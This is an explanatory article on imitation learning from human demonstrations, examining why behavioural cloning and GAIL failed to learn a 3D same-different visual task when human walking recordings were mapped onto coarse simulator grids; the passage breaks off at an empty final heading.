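# Imitation learning from human demonstrations in simplified simulators: why behavioural cloning and GAIL can fail

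## Background: two ways to learn from demonstrations, and what a simplified simulator changes

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, acquires a skill from records of an expert, who may be a person or another program. The learner often practises in a simulator, a software model of the place where the task happens. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, note that the field began with attempts to mimic people at specific tasks and has since widened to learning from any agent that has the skill.

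Two of the best-known imitation learning methods are behavioural cloning (BC), which fits the learner directly to the expert's recorded choices, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards the learner when a classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. Both work well in some settings, but both failed in the experiment that Solbach and Tsotsos (2025) report in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design*. The recordings came from people walking freely round a room, while the learner had only a small grid of viewpoints. Determining whether the grid caused the failures is difficult and requires some terminology.

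### States, actions and policies

A learner walks round a table to inspect a jug and must say whether it is cracked. Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action (the dynamics), and a reward. In this example, the learner can stand at eight places round the table, numbered 0 to 7 clockwise. A state is the learner's place together with the condition of the jug. The four actions are to step clockwise, step anticlockwise, answer "cracked" and answer "sound". Under the dynamics, a clockwise step from place 2 always leads to place 3. The reward might be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there.

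The learner does not see the whole state, only an observation, which here is the camera image. From place 0, the image may show the handle while the crack is on the far side. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out that the usual algorithms still run with observations in place of states, though the missing information may hurt performance. Giving the learner a few recent observations, or using a network with memory, can recover some of that information.

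A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An episode is one complete run, here from the first look to the answer. A demonstration is a record, in order, of what the expert observed and did during an episode.

One further notion does a lot of work in GAIL. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less. In the definition that Ho and Ermon (2016) use in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*,

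ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

where t counts the steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount. Take γ = 0.9 and a policy that starts at place 0, steps clockwise twice and answers at place 2. Its occupancy measure is 1 for stepping clockwise at place 0, 0.9 for stepping clockwise at place 1, 0.81 for answering at place 2, and zero for everything else. Within one fixed environment each policy has exactly one occupancy measure, and each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. So "act like the expert" and "match the expert's occupancy measure" come to the same thing, as long as the environment really is fixed.

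### Behavioural cloning

BC treats imitation as a prediction exercise. It cuts the demonstrations into separate pairs, each holding a state sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the expert took there, and then adjusts the policy's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ).

Each term is small when the policy gives the expert's action a high probability. The term is 0.105 at probability 0.9, 0.693 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. This version suits a short list of actions like the one at the table. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, Santana gives the common alternative, which is the squared distance between the expert's action and the predicted one.

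Training needs an action label on every example, but no simulator or reward. Each label must be something the policy can output. A policy with four possible outputs (two steps, two answers) cannot output "turned eleven degrees and leaned forward", so somebody has to convert that movement into one of the four before the sum above can be computed.

The formula also treats the pairs as independent, although consecutive moments of a walk are not. It scores the policy only in states the expert visited, so small mistakes can carry the learner into states the data doesn't cover and then compound. Ho and Ermon give this as the reason BC tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

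### Generative adversarial imitation learning

GAIL adds a second model, the discriminator. It takes a state and an action and outputs D, the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. Training is a loop:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator for a batch of episodes and store the pairs of state and action.
2. Train the discriminator on these pairs and the expert's, with the loss −ln D on each expert pair and −ln(1 − D) on each learner pair.
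3. Give the learner, at every step, the reward r = −ln(1 − D).
4. Update the policy to raise the total reward it can expect, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).
5. Go back to the first step with the new policy.

PPO is a general algorithm for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. It runs the policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes them more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in a single update. This limit matters in GAIL because the reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns.

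The reward is 0.105 for a pair with D = 0.1, 0.693 for one with D = 0.5 and 2.3 for one with D = 0.9. It is never negative, which causes problems when the learner controls how long an episode lasts.

The original paper uses the opposite convention. Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that a pair came from the learner, and their policy minimises a cost, log D, using an older algorithm called trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Replacing D with 1 − D turns their cost into the negative of the reward above. Santana notes that most modern implementations use the convention given here.

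What does the discriminator learn if training goes well? With equally many pairs from each side, the output that minimises its loss is

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)),

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. If the expert answers from place 2 three times as often as the learner does, D there is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. As the learner takes up the habit, D sinks towards one half. When the two measures agree everywhere, D is one half everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than a coin toss. Ho and Ermon proved that, with an ideal discriminator, the loop minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. (Their full objective also contains an optional bonus for randomness in the policy.)

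"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" compared GAIL with BC and two older methods on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, in which a humanoid figure has to run, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while BC never got past 60%. BC did better than GAIL on one task, Reacher, where it needed less expert data.

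But the experts in these experiments were policies, not people. Ho and Ermon had trained them with TRPO on the same tasks in the same simulator, so expert and learner had the same body, sensors and physics. The results are good evidence that GAIL can learn well from little expert data, but they are no evidence about what happens when the expert's body, sensors or physics differ from the learner's. GAIL also needed a lot of practice in the simulator, about as much as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward.

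### What both methods take for granted

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis classify both BC and GAIL as "explicit imitation", where the expert's data include actions as well as states. In the formulas above, s and a stand for what the expert saw and did, and also for what the learner sees and can do. The mathematics includes no check that the two are the same.

In the textbook setting Santana describes, the expert controls the learner's own body, for instance with a joystick or keyboard, so the learner can perform every recorded action. Ho and Ermon likewise assume that the expert's trajectories come from running the expert's policy in the learner's environment.

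Shared dynamics are the easiest part of this to overlook. BC never consults the dynamics during training, but copying "step clockwise" is only useful if the step takes the learner where it took the expert. For GAIL the assumption sits inside the theory. An occupancy measure is valid only if it balances:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ P(s | s′, a) ρ(s′, a).

The weight on a state equals the probability p₀ of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from other states. This flow depends on the dynamics P.

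If the person in the table's example has long legs, each stride covers two places, and the recording shows places 0, 2 and 4. With γ = 0.9, the expert's weight on place 2 is 0.9. The learner moves one place at a time, so it can enter place 2 only from place 1 or place 3, and the expert's weight on both of those is zero. The left side of the equation is therefore 0.9 and the right side is 0, so no policy available to the learner has this occupancy measure. GAIL will still run and may settle on a tolerable policy, but it cannot imitate the expert exactly.

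Both methods also assume that the learner has the information the expert acted on. A person who saw the crack from place 4 and remembers it will answer correctly from place 0, where the learner's camera shows only a handle.

### Why simulators are simplified

Despite these problems, there are good practical reasons to train in a simplified simulator rather than a faithful copy of the expert's world.

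The first advantage of a simplified simulator is speed. Solbach and Tsotsos built theirs in the Unity game engine because reinforcement learning often requires millions of trials. Their human participants, who judged whether two objects were the same, took 47.5 seconds per trial on average. At that pace, a million trials would take about 550 days without a break.

Simplifying the simulator also makes the search smaller. Solbach and Tsotsos counted over 500 million states when the learner could move and turn freely, even with steps restricted to 5 centimetres and turns to 5 degrees. Their grids have between 6 and 96 viewpoints, with a choice of two objects to look at from each. That gives between 12 and 192 states, so even the largest grid is about 2.6 million times smaller than the free version. A learner that starts by acting more or less at random, and gets feedback on whether it was right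 only at the end of an episode, has a far better chance of finding something useful in one of these grids.

Simulators usually simplify actions, observations and the treatment of time. Simplifying the actions replaces walking, leaning and turning the head with a choice from a list. Simplifying the observations fixes what the learner sees at each place, so there is no equivalent of a person's sideways glance or the view while moving between places.

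Simulators can also simplify time, which is less obvious. If the person looks at the handle for four seconds, a tracker taking 120 readings a second logs 480 readings of standing still, while the simulator may count the whole look as one step. With γ = 0.99, the next action has weight 0.99 in the occupancy measure if it comes after one step, but 0.008 if it comes after 480. The way an episode ends can also change. The person finishes by saying "cracked" aloud, but if the equipment logged only head movements, the dataset has no example of answering, which is the only action the task reward depends on.

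### The correspondence problem

Roboticists faced this difficulty, which they call the correspondence problem, long before GAIL. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) describes it as the search for a mapping between teacher and learner that lets information pass from one to the other. A robot's camera registers changes differently from a human eye, and its gripper applies force differently from a hand.

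The term is still current. *Hand2Robot* (2026), a paper on teaching household robots from people's hand movements, divides the problem into matching actions, matching perception and coping with different bodies. It also gives two examples of human behaviour that does not carry over. A person may start with their hands where the robot cannot reach, which the robot cannot copy, or may pause before touching an object, which the robot does not need to copy. Similarly, people at the table step back, outside all eight places, to see the whole jug, and they stand still to think.

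*A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) draws the most useful distinction for demonstrations recorded in one world and used in another. The record mapping leads from what happened to what the equipment recorded. The embodiment mapping leads from that recording to what the learner can observe and do. *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents* (2016) explains the embodiment mapping in terms of whether the learner can carry out the recorded actions unchanged, with similar results, or whether someone must first adapt the recordings for the learner.

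Either mapping can be trivial, and both nearly are when a person steers a robot that logs its own sensors and commands. This is why Chernova and Thomaz regard direct control as the simplest case. When a person wears motion sensors, the record of the movement may be excellent, but the person's body still differs from the learner's. When the only record is video, the actions have to be guessed, and both mappings need work. However, steering a robot can be unnatural or impossible, and people may show a task better with their own bodies.

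The order of the two mappings matters because no later conversion can recover what the equipment failed to record, such as where the eyes point when only the head is tracked. Damage from the embodiment mapping is easier to undo, because the original recordings still exist and a researcher can convert them again or change the simulator.

"Semantic gap" is a newer and looser term. Solbach and Tsotsos use it for the gap between continuous human demonstrations and a simplified, discrete simulation, which they consider the likely reason BC and GAIL failed. A workable definition is a mismatch in which a recorded human action no longer has the same meaning or effect once it is translated into the simulator's terms.

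Suppose the eight places lie on a circle 1.5 metres from the jug, so neighbours are about 1.18 metres apart along the circle. The researcher also adds a fifth action, "stay", to the learner's four, to label moments when the person remains at one place. A person at place 0 finds the handle in the way and leans 30 centimetres to the right, which lets them see behind it. Place 0 is still the nearest place, so the converted record labels the lean "stay". A learner that stays in the simulator gets the same view, with the handle still in the way. BC will nonetheless raise the probability of staying, and GAIL's discriminator will learn to classify staying as expert behaviour.

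"Semantic gap" describes a mismatch between a set of recordings and a simulator, but no agreed formula measures its size. By contrast, one can compute the BC loss on a dataset, estimate the divergence between two occupancy measures, or measure how many centimetres each recorded position moved when it was placed on the grid. The term fits the leaning person, the long strides and the missing answers equally well, although these are different faults that need different fixes.

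## The Same-Different experiment, in which both methods failed

The participants in the recordings had volunteered for a psychology experiment on how people move their eyes, heads and bodies to solve a visual problem, and were not trying to teach a machine. *The psychophysics of human three-dimensional active visuospatial problem-solving* (Solbach and Tsotsos, 2023) describes how 47 people examined two solid objects and judged whether they had the same shape.

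Psychologists call this a same-different task. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler made it famous in 1971 with drawings of block figures. They found that the time people needed to confirm a match rose linearly with the angle between the two figures. Their subjects sat still and looked at flat pictures, whereas the people in the 2023 experiment could walk around.

### The human experiment

The objects came from a set of twelve block figures at three levels of complexity. Each was roughly 12 by 14 by 18 centimetres, and all had the same colour and texture, so only shape could distinguish them. In each trial, two of them stood on posts, turned 0, 90 or 180 degrees relative to each other. The volunteer started facing a curtain, turned round at a signal, and could then move anywhere in an area of about 3.4 by 4.3 metres. The volunteer was not allowed to touch the objects but had no time limit.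 To answer, the volunteer turned away from the objects again and said whether they were the same.

Each person did 18 trials, for a total of 846. A tracking system logged head position and direction 120 times a second, and eye-tracking glasses logged gaze 50 times a second. Software then grouped the gaze readings into fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

People answered correctly 93.8% of the time. On average, they took 47.5 seconds, moved their heads 16.6 metres and made 92 fixations per trial, but trials varied widely. The quickest took 4.2 seconds and the slowest 298, and the number of fixations ranged from 6 to about 800. Accuracy was 96.1% for the simplest objects and 91.2% for the most complex, although this difference was not statistically significant.

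Practice cut the median time from about 47 seconds in the first trial to 29 seconds by the fifth and sixth, but it did not make people more accurate. This is convenient for imitation learning, because even the first recordings show people who can already do the task. However, people looked and moved more than usual on trials they got wrong, so those trials would contribute a disproportionate share of the fixations in unfiltered data.

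In their November 2025 imitation study, Solbach and Tsotsos used 791 of the 846 trials and did not explain what happened to the other 55. About 794 trials ended in a correct answer, so they may have excluded the incorrect trials, but this is a guess, and the numbers don't quite match.

### The simulated room

Solbach and Tsotsos rebuilt the experiment with ML-Agents, Unity's toolkit for training learners. The virtual room measures 3 by 4 metres and copies the layout and lighting of the real one. The two objects sit 1.2 metres apart at a height of 1.5 metres. The learner's single camera gives it a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels.

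The room comes in seven versions: a continuous one, where the learner moves freely, and grids of 6, 12, 24, 48, 72 and 96 viewpoints. In every version the learner has to end the episode by answering "same" or "different".

A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. There is a penalty of 0.01 for looking at neither object, and the same penalty for choosing a viewpoint outside the room. Useful looks earn no reward, so a learner that studies both objects from six sides and answers correctly gets the same reward as one that glances at a single object and guesses right. Rewards that arrive almost entirely at the end are called sparse. They slow learning because the learner has to work out which of its earlier looks helped.

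### The results

Solbach and Tsotsos first trained PPO on the task reward, without demonstrations. They trained each configuration twelve times and stopped a run once its reward had been flat for at least five million episodes. On the grid with 6 viewpoints, PPO reached 94.1% accuracy, about the same as people. It took 5.65 looks on average, far fewer than a person, and relied heavily on one viewpoint. On all the larger grids, its accuracy was around 50%. In the continuous room, it was 0%, because the learner often didn't answer.

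They then added the human recordings, after assigning each fixation to the nearest viewpoint on the grid. PPO remained the underlying training algorithm for both BC and GAIL.

| Training | Version of the room | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 6 viewpoints | 94.1% correct |
| PPO alone | 12 to 96 viewpoints | about 50% correct |
| PPO alone | continuous | 0% correct, often no answer |
| PPO with BC | grids, 72 attempts | reward about 0.0 over 12 million episodes |
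| PPO with GAIL | grids, unknown number of attempts | no attempt succeeded |

BC performed worse than GAIL. Solbach and Tsotsos show one typical GAIL run, on the grid with 48 viewpoints, in which the reward levelled off after 2.5 million episodes.

A reward of 0.0 may look like a neutral result, but it is what guessing earns. If the learner always answers and is right with probability p, its average reward, leaving aside the small penalties, is

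p · (+1) + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1.

This is 0 at 50% accuracy (p = 0.5), 0.10 at 55%, and 0.88 at the 94.1% that PPO reached on the smallest grid. A curve that stays around 0.0 therefore indicates little or no partial success.

A learner can also earn nothing by continuing to look at the objects and never answering. If it answers in only a fraction q of episodes, its average reward is q(2p − 1), which is 0 when q is 0, whatever its accuracy p. Solbach and Tsotsos do not report how often the BC learners answered or how many answers were right, so the reward alone cannot show whether these learners were guessing or not answering.

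Solbach (2022), in *Active Observers in a 3D World*, trained PPO and soft actor-critic without demonstrations on several versions of the same task in an earlier simulator. In the three-dimensional versions, the reward was almost always 0.0. These learners averaged half a movement per episode and went straight to a guess. A learner that also copies people who looked 92 times might well behave differently.

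### The case for a semantic gap

Solbach and Tsotsos offer the semantic gap only as the likely cause of the imitation failures, and they ran no experiment to test it.

The best evidence for their view comes from the smallest grid. PPO alone solved it, and they report no run with demonstrations that did. The 72 BC attempts were probably twelve on each of the six grids, although the paper does not give the breakdown. If so, twelve learners with human demonstrations failed on a grid that the same algorithm solved without them. If the demonstrations had simply been unhelpful, PPO should still have solved the grid. They seem to have done harm, as one would expect if the converted recordings taught the wrong lesson.

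A result from the same software also supports this. According to Unity's *ML-Agents Theory*, the guide to how the toolkit works, six episodes of demonstrations can cut the number of training steps by more than a factor of four in an example called Pyramids. The toolkit records demonstrations inside the simulator, so they already consist of the learner's own observations and actions. The support is weak because Pyramids is a different task and the example combines BC and GAIL with the task reward and a curiosity bonus. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the toolkit's imitation methods simply don't work.

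The more reliably PPO succeeds on the smallest grid, the more surprising twelve failures there are, but its success rate is unknown. Solbach and Tsotsos excluded runs that failed because of an unlucky random start or because the learner suddenly lost what it had learned, and they do not say how many. If half of all PPO runs succeed on this grid, twelve failures in a row would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times. If only one in ten succeeds, it would happen 28% of the time, and the demonstrations might have had no effect.

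### Failures that need no semantic gap

The other five grids say almost nothing about the demonstrations, because PPO failed there without any. A learner that cannot find the answer from the task reward, and still cannot find it with human recordings added, may have had bad recordings or may just have had a hard task. (The larger grids are not hopeless for PPO: it learned some of them once Solbach and Tsotsos arranged the problem as a series of graded lessons.)

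Comparing the grids could have been a good test of whether the trouble comes from squeezing free movement into a few positions. If it does, it should be worst with 6 viewpoints and shrink as the grid gets finer, since the nearest of 96 viewpoints is usually much closer to where the person really stood. But PPO can solve only the 6-viewpoint grid unaided. On the finer grids, where the demonstrations should fit better, any benefit would have to show up on a task that PPO can't solve on its own.

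Solbach had already had this difficulty without using human recordings. One of his simplified versions let the learner jump between 700 positions, aimed the camera at an object automatically, and replaced the block figures with a plain sphere and cube. Neither algorithm learned it. He tried dozens of settings and about a dozen reward functions, but none of the three-dimensional versions worked. The learner improved only when he made the task two-dimensional. It reached 69.5% accuracy on a grid of 25 cells seen from above, and 95.3% when it only had to switch its view between two objects.

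Solbach gave a different explanation at the time. He argued that people solve the task by planning and testing hypotheses, which reinforcement learning does not do. Trial and error, he argued, could succeed only in a small domain with enough data to imitate, and he thought the same-different task offered neither. Solbach and Tsotsos (2025) also blamed reinforcement learning itself in *Deep Reinforcement Learning's Struggle with Visuospatial Reasoning*, a conference abstract from May of that year. They added that they had simplified the task until it had "only distant relevance" to the human one. The authors have at various times blamed the learning method, the amount of data and the fit between data and simulator, and their experiments don't separate these causes.

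The amount of data deserves more attention than the 2025 study gives it. At 92 fixations per trial, 791 trials give about 73,000 examples of where to look next, which is plenty for a grid with a dozen states. But each trial has only one answer, so at most 791 examples, about 1% of the total, show how to judge whether two shapes match. PPO on the smallest grid, at fewer than six looks per episode, collects that many answers in about five updates. A small network starting from scratch would struggle to learn shape comparison from 791 cases, even if a person had recorded them all inside the simulator. Solbach and Tsotsos cite earlier work in which neural networks found same-different problems hard even in two dimensions and had trouble generalising beyond memorised examples.

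### Settings that could have caused trouble

According to the training settings in the appendix to the 2025 study, BC ran inside PPO, whereas textbook BC runs on its own. The learner therefore received some updates that raised its expected reward and others that moved its choices towards the human ones.

The pull was probably very strong. Solbach and Tsotsos set its strength to 0.5, so imitation updates used half of PPO's learning rate. That strength is the top of the usual range in Unity's *Training Configuration File*, the reference page for these settings. They also kept imitation on throughout training, although Unity notes that it is often better to stop once the learner has begun to see rewards. Most importantly, they set the toolkit to go through all the demonstrations five times at every update.

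A rough calculation shows the imbalance between imitation and PPO. If each fixation became one demonstration step, five passes through 73,000 steps in batches of 128 would make about 2,850 adjustments to the network. PPO learns only from the 1,024 steps it has just collected, which is 8 batches per pass. The appendix doesn't give the number of passes, but the toolkit's default of three would make 24 adjustments. Even at half the learning rate, imitation would have far outweighed anything the network learned from the task reward.

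Copying the human pace would have made this worse. In 1,024 steps, a learner that answers after 6 looks gets well over a hundred rewards, while one that answers after 92 gets about 11. Solbach and Tsotsos also used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 92 steps ahead counts for only 0.40 of its value.

An excessive weight on imitation explains why PPO could not correct the learner's behaviour, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Strong imitation of good, usable demonstrations ought to produce a learner that does about as well as people, so something else must have made these demonstrations poor training data. The cause could be the conversion to grid positions, the shortage of answers, or the fact that the settings list no memory, whereas people remember one object while they look at the other.

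For GAIL the settings raise more doubts:

- The appendix gives the discriminator's learning rate as 128. Unity gives a usual range of 0.00001 to 0.001, so 128 is 128,000 times the highest normal value. The next row of the appendix, for the number of hidden units, also reads 128, so this is very likely a copying error. The rate that Solbach and Tsotsos really used remains unknown.
- The discriminator saw observations but not actions, which is the toolkit's default. This makes the method a form of state-only imitation, unlike the original GAIL.
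- The discount for the GAIL reward was 0.99, against a usual range of 0.8 to 0.9. The learner therefore gave much more weight than usual to imitation rewards far in the future.

The policy network was also small, with two convolutional layers followed by two hidden layers. PPO solved the smallest grid with the same network, so its size is less of a concern, but it may still have been too small to learn both the comparison and the more varied way people look around.

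Solbach and Tsotsos report no ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time to see which one matters. For example, they could have recorded the successful PPO learner on the smallest grid and trained BC and GAIL on those recordings. If the two methods had then succeeded, that would have ruled out the software and settings as the cause and made the human data a more likely one. If they had still failed, a mismatch between the expert's and learner's positions and actions could not have been the only problem.

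### What remains unclear

The most important missing detail is whether the GAIL learners still received the task reward. The BC learners almost certainly did, because their PPO settings were unchanged and included a weight of 1.0 on that reward. The evidence for GAIL is mixed. Solbach and Tsotsos introduce it as a method that works "without an explicit reward function", but the toolkit turns the task reward on by default, and Unity describes GAIL as usable with or without it.

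How to interpret the GAIL failures depends on whether the task reward was on. If it was off, the learner had no direct signal of whether an answer was right. The comparison with PPO on the smallest grid would then be unfair, since GAIL lacked the signal that let PPO succeed. If the task reward was on, the learner had to balance it against an imitation reward with a strength of 1.0. Unity advises keeping that strength below about 0.1 when combining human demonstrations with a task reward, so that the learner focuses on the task instead of copying people exactly.

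The length of training is also uncertain. Solbach and Tsotsos report that BC ran for 12 million episodes, but their settings cap a run at 100 million steps. Both can be true only if episodes averaged about eight steps or fewer, which is far shorter than the human recordings. The 12 million may instead be steps, which would be only about 130,000 episodes if each were as long as the human ones. Such a mistake is plausible because elsewhere in the study the text refers to episodes while the caption of the matching graph refers to training steps.

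The training runs might have been too short. One of Solbach's earlier PPO runs, on a much simpler four-cell version, fell to a reward of −1.0 at 10 million steps and only steadied after about 18 million, eventually reaching about 0.6. But the BC curves were flat rather than unstable, and they showed no particular sign of being about to improve.

Solbach and Tsotsos describe how they placed fixations on the grid, but they do not say whether or how they converted a person's spoken or recorded answer into the learner's action of answering.

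## Turning human recordings into simulator steps

To train a learner on a recording of someone walking round a room, researchers must first turn the recording into a list of steps. Each step needs an observation the learner could have had and, for BC, an action it could have taken. This conversion has five operations: sampling the person's movements, dividing the samples into decisions, placing each decision in one of the simulator's states, working out which action leads to the next state, and generating the image the learner would have seen there.

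Solbach and Tsotsos describe their own conversion in a few lines. They moved each fixation to the nearest viewpoint, kept the order and timing, ignored movements between fixations, and assumed the person was looking at the centre of an object. The figures below for how much this discards are calculated from the averages reported for all 846 human trials, not counted from the converted data.

### Sampling and dividing the recording

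In *PESAO*, Solbach and Tsotsos (2020) describe recording equipment that tracks the head and eyes, films what the person sees, and logs their answers. Software then aligns these streams by their time stamps.

Alignment matters because a movement from the wrong moment is a wrong label for the image. The time the learner takes to compute its actions can matter too. *ZETA* (2026), which trains a model to play a video game, puts video frames and controller logs on one timeline, then trains the model to predict the controller inputs from 200 to 400 milliseconds after each frame. This lets the game carry out one set of inputs while the model computes the next.

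An average Same-Different trial lasts 47.5 seconds and yields 5,700 head positions and about 2,400 gaze readings. Grouping the gaze readings into fixations leaves 92 fixations, or one for every 62 head positions. A fixation lasts as long as the gaze moves slower than 30 degrees per second, but the head can keep moving during that time. People moved their heads about 18 centimetres per fixation on average, so using a single head position for each fixation is already an approximation.

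The length of a look is also hard to preserve, because the simulator counts each look as one step. A researcher could split a long look into several steps, but the steps would all be identical.

A step could also reasonably cover a run of consecutive looks at one object instead of a single fixation. Solbach and Tsotsos found that only 18.7% of looks at the objects were single looks before the person switched to the other object. The rest came in runs of two or more. Their distribution of run lengths implies roughly 35 to 40 runs per trial. With one step per run, an average demonstration would have that many steps instead of 92, and the final answer would make up nearly 3% of the labels instead of 1%.

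### Placing each look on the grid

A grid with 12 viewpoints has 24 states, so after conversion at least 68 of a person's 92 looks must repeat an earlier one. Long trials are worse because one with 800 looks has at least 776 repeats.

| Viewpoints | States | Looks that must repeat, out of 92 | Average shift in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 80 | 54 cm |
| 12 | 24 | 68 | 38 cm |
| 24 | 48 | 44 | 27 cm |
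| 48 | 96 | 0 | 19 cm |
| 72 | 144 | 0 | 16 cm |
| 96 | 192 | 0 | 14 cm |

The zeros mean only that repeats aren't inevitable on the finer grids. Many repeats are still likely, because people often look at the same object several times in a row while barely moving.

The last column is a rough estimate of how far the conversion moves each person. It assumes that each viewpoint represents an equal square of the 3 by 4 metre floor and that people are equally likely to stand anywhere in that square. At one metre from an object, a sideways shift of 38 centimetres turns the line of sight by about 21 degrees, which can easily hide or reveal part of a block figure.

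The grid also cannot represent crouching, or which part of an object the person was examining. The glasses measured gaze to within about 1.4 degrees, which is 2.5 centimetres at one metre. The objects were 12 to 18 centimetres across, so the recording could often have shown which part the person was looking at. In one trial, Solbach and Tsotsos saw the gaze go back and forth between similar-looking parts of the two objects, apparently to compare them. After conversion, the data show only that the person looked at the left object, then the right, then the left again.

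Repeated steps are a problem because the simulator returns the same image each time. When a person leans slightly sideways to see past a jug's handle, the movement gives them new information, but converting it to simulator steps can turn it into the same viewpoint and object chosen twice. A learner without memory that copies this ends up in the same situation as before, so it is just as likely to repeat the action.

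The shortage of answers makes this loop harder to escape. BC minimises its loss by matching how often each action follows that image in the data. Only about 1% of the labels are answers, so a perfect clone that sampled from these probabilities would take around 90 looks to answer. A clone that always chose its most probable action would probably never answer.

Ordinary accuracy would hide this, since a model that never answers is right about whether to answer 99% of the time. Similarly, *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) warns that models that infer key presses from game videos can have high overall accuracy but still fail on rare actions.

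### Working out the actions

The actions are easier to infer if the learner can jump to any viewpoint, because each action is then just the choice of viewpoint and object in the person's next look. Solbach and Tsotsos call their grid version a "selection task", which suggests that its learner can jump this way, but they do not describe how they obtained the actions.

If the learner can move only between neighbouring viewpoints, the conversion must add intermediate steps when a person crosses the room between two looks. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020) similarly converted the continuous paths of navigation programs to a network of fixed viewpoints, always choosing the nearest viewpoint no more than one step away. The converted paths often zigzagged, oscillated or had large errors, because the programs had moved through spaces that the network did not cover.

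Another approach is to learn which actions produce which movements. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), the learner first tries out actions and trains a model to identify which action leads from one state to the next. The model then labels each change of state in the demonstrations with the most likely action, and the learner is trained on the labelled demonstrations with ordinary BC.

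This works only if there is one likely action for each change. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, notes that the assumption fails when several actions have the same outcome. This happens in the Same-Different task, where people turned away from the objects before giving either answer, so their movements cannot show which one they gave. The answer has to come from the log that the equipment kept. Any answers missing from the converted demonstrations were therefore lost during conversion.

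Even an accurate record of actions can be ambiguous. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a game-playing model on videos that show a picture of the player's controller on screen. The researchers' software read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. But players had different sensitivity settings and button assignments, so the same input could have different effects in different videos.

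### Generating the observations

A researcher can take the observations either from the video recorded by the person's glasses or from images the simulator renders at the assigned viewpoint. The video shows what the person saw, but from places the learner can't reach. The rendered images look like what the learner will see in training, but may not contain the detail the person was responding to.

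Rendering has the advantage that the simulator can supply both the image and the action in each training pair. *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (2026) uses rendering to convert paths in the opposite direction, from a coarse simulator to a continuous one. A program follows each path of fixed viewpoints through the continuous simulator, and the researchers store its actions and the rendered images. They discard any path on which the program reaches a fixed limit on actions.

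### A conversion that was tested

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, converted human driving into simulator steps and measured how much the conversion degraded it. They used logs of nine-second drives to keep a simulated driver's habits close to human ones. The simulator moves a car in steps of a tenth of a second, and each action specifies the distance forward (Δx), the distance sideways (Δy) and the change of heading (Δψ).

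The logs contain positions and headings but no such actions, so Cornelisse and colleagues ran the simulator's equations backwards. For a car that goes from position (x, y) and heading ψ to (x′, y′) and ψ′,

Δx = cos ψ · (x′ − x) + sin ψ · (y′ − y),

Δy = −sin ψ · (x′ − x) + cos ψ · (y′ − y),

Δψ = ψ′ − ψ.

If a car is heading along the y axis (ψ = 90°) and its y coordinate grows by one metre, then Δx = 1 and Δy = 0, which means one metre straight ahead. Cornelisse and colleagues then clipped each value to the range the simulator allows and rounded it to the nearest permitted value. The range covered nearly all real driving, and only 0.71% of heading changes fell outside it.

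They then replayed the inferred actions in the simulator, once with rounding and once without, over 10,240 samples:

| | Unrounded actions | Rounded actions |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the logged path | 0.001 m | 0.097 m |
| Collisions | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Drives that left the road | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Average share of the route completed | 100% | 100% |

Running the actions with and without rounding separates error caused by the simulated car's limits from error caused by rounding. The unrounded actions reproduced the human path almost exactly, so the simulated car can do what the real one did. Rounding therefore accounts for nearly all of the remaining error. The paper gives 512 permitted values for each part of the action when describing this test, but smaller numbers elsewhere.

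Cornelisse and colleagues created the training data by putting the car into each logged state and recording the observation the simulator produced. The learner could therefore receive any of these observations itself, and it can take the action paired with each one, with nearly the same effect as the person's action.

Stepping the car forward with the rounded actions would make every observation the exact result of the previous action, but the rounding errors would add up and the car would drift from the human path. Cornelisse and colleagues avoided the drift by moving the car to the next logged state after every step. The next observation therefore comes from a state slightly different from the one the action would have produced.

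The good result does not carry over to the Same-Different grids, because the driving simulator has hundreds of values for each part of an action and a car that moves much like the real one, whereas the grid replaces free walking with as few as six viewpoints. The same two replays could be run for the Same-Different task, first in the continuous room and then on each grid, but Solbach and Tsotsos report no such test.

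### Labels that leak through the inputs

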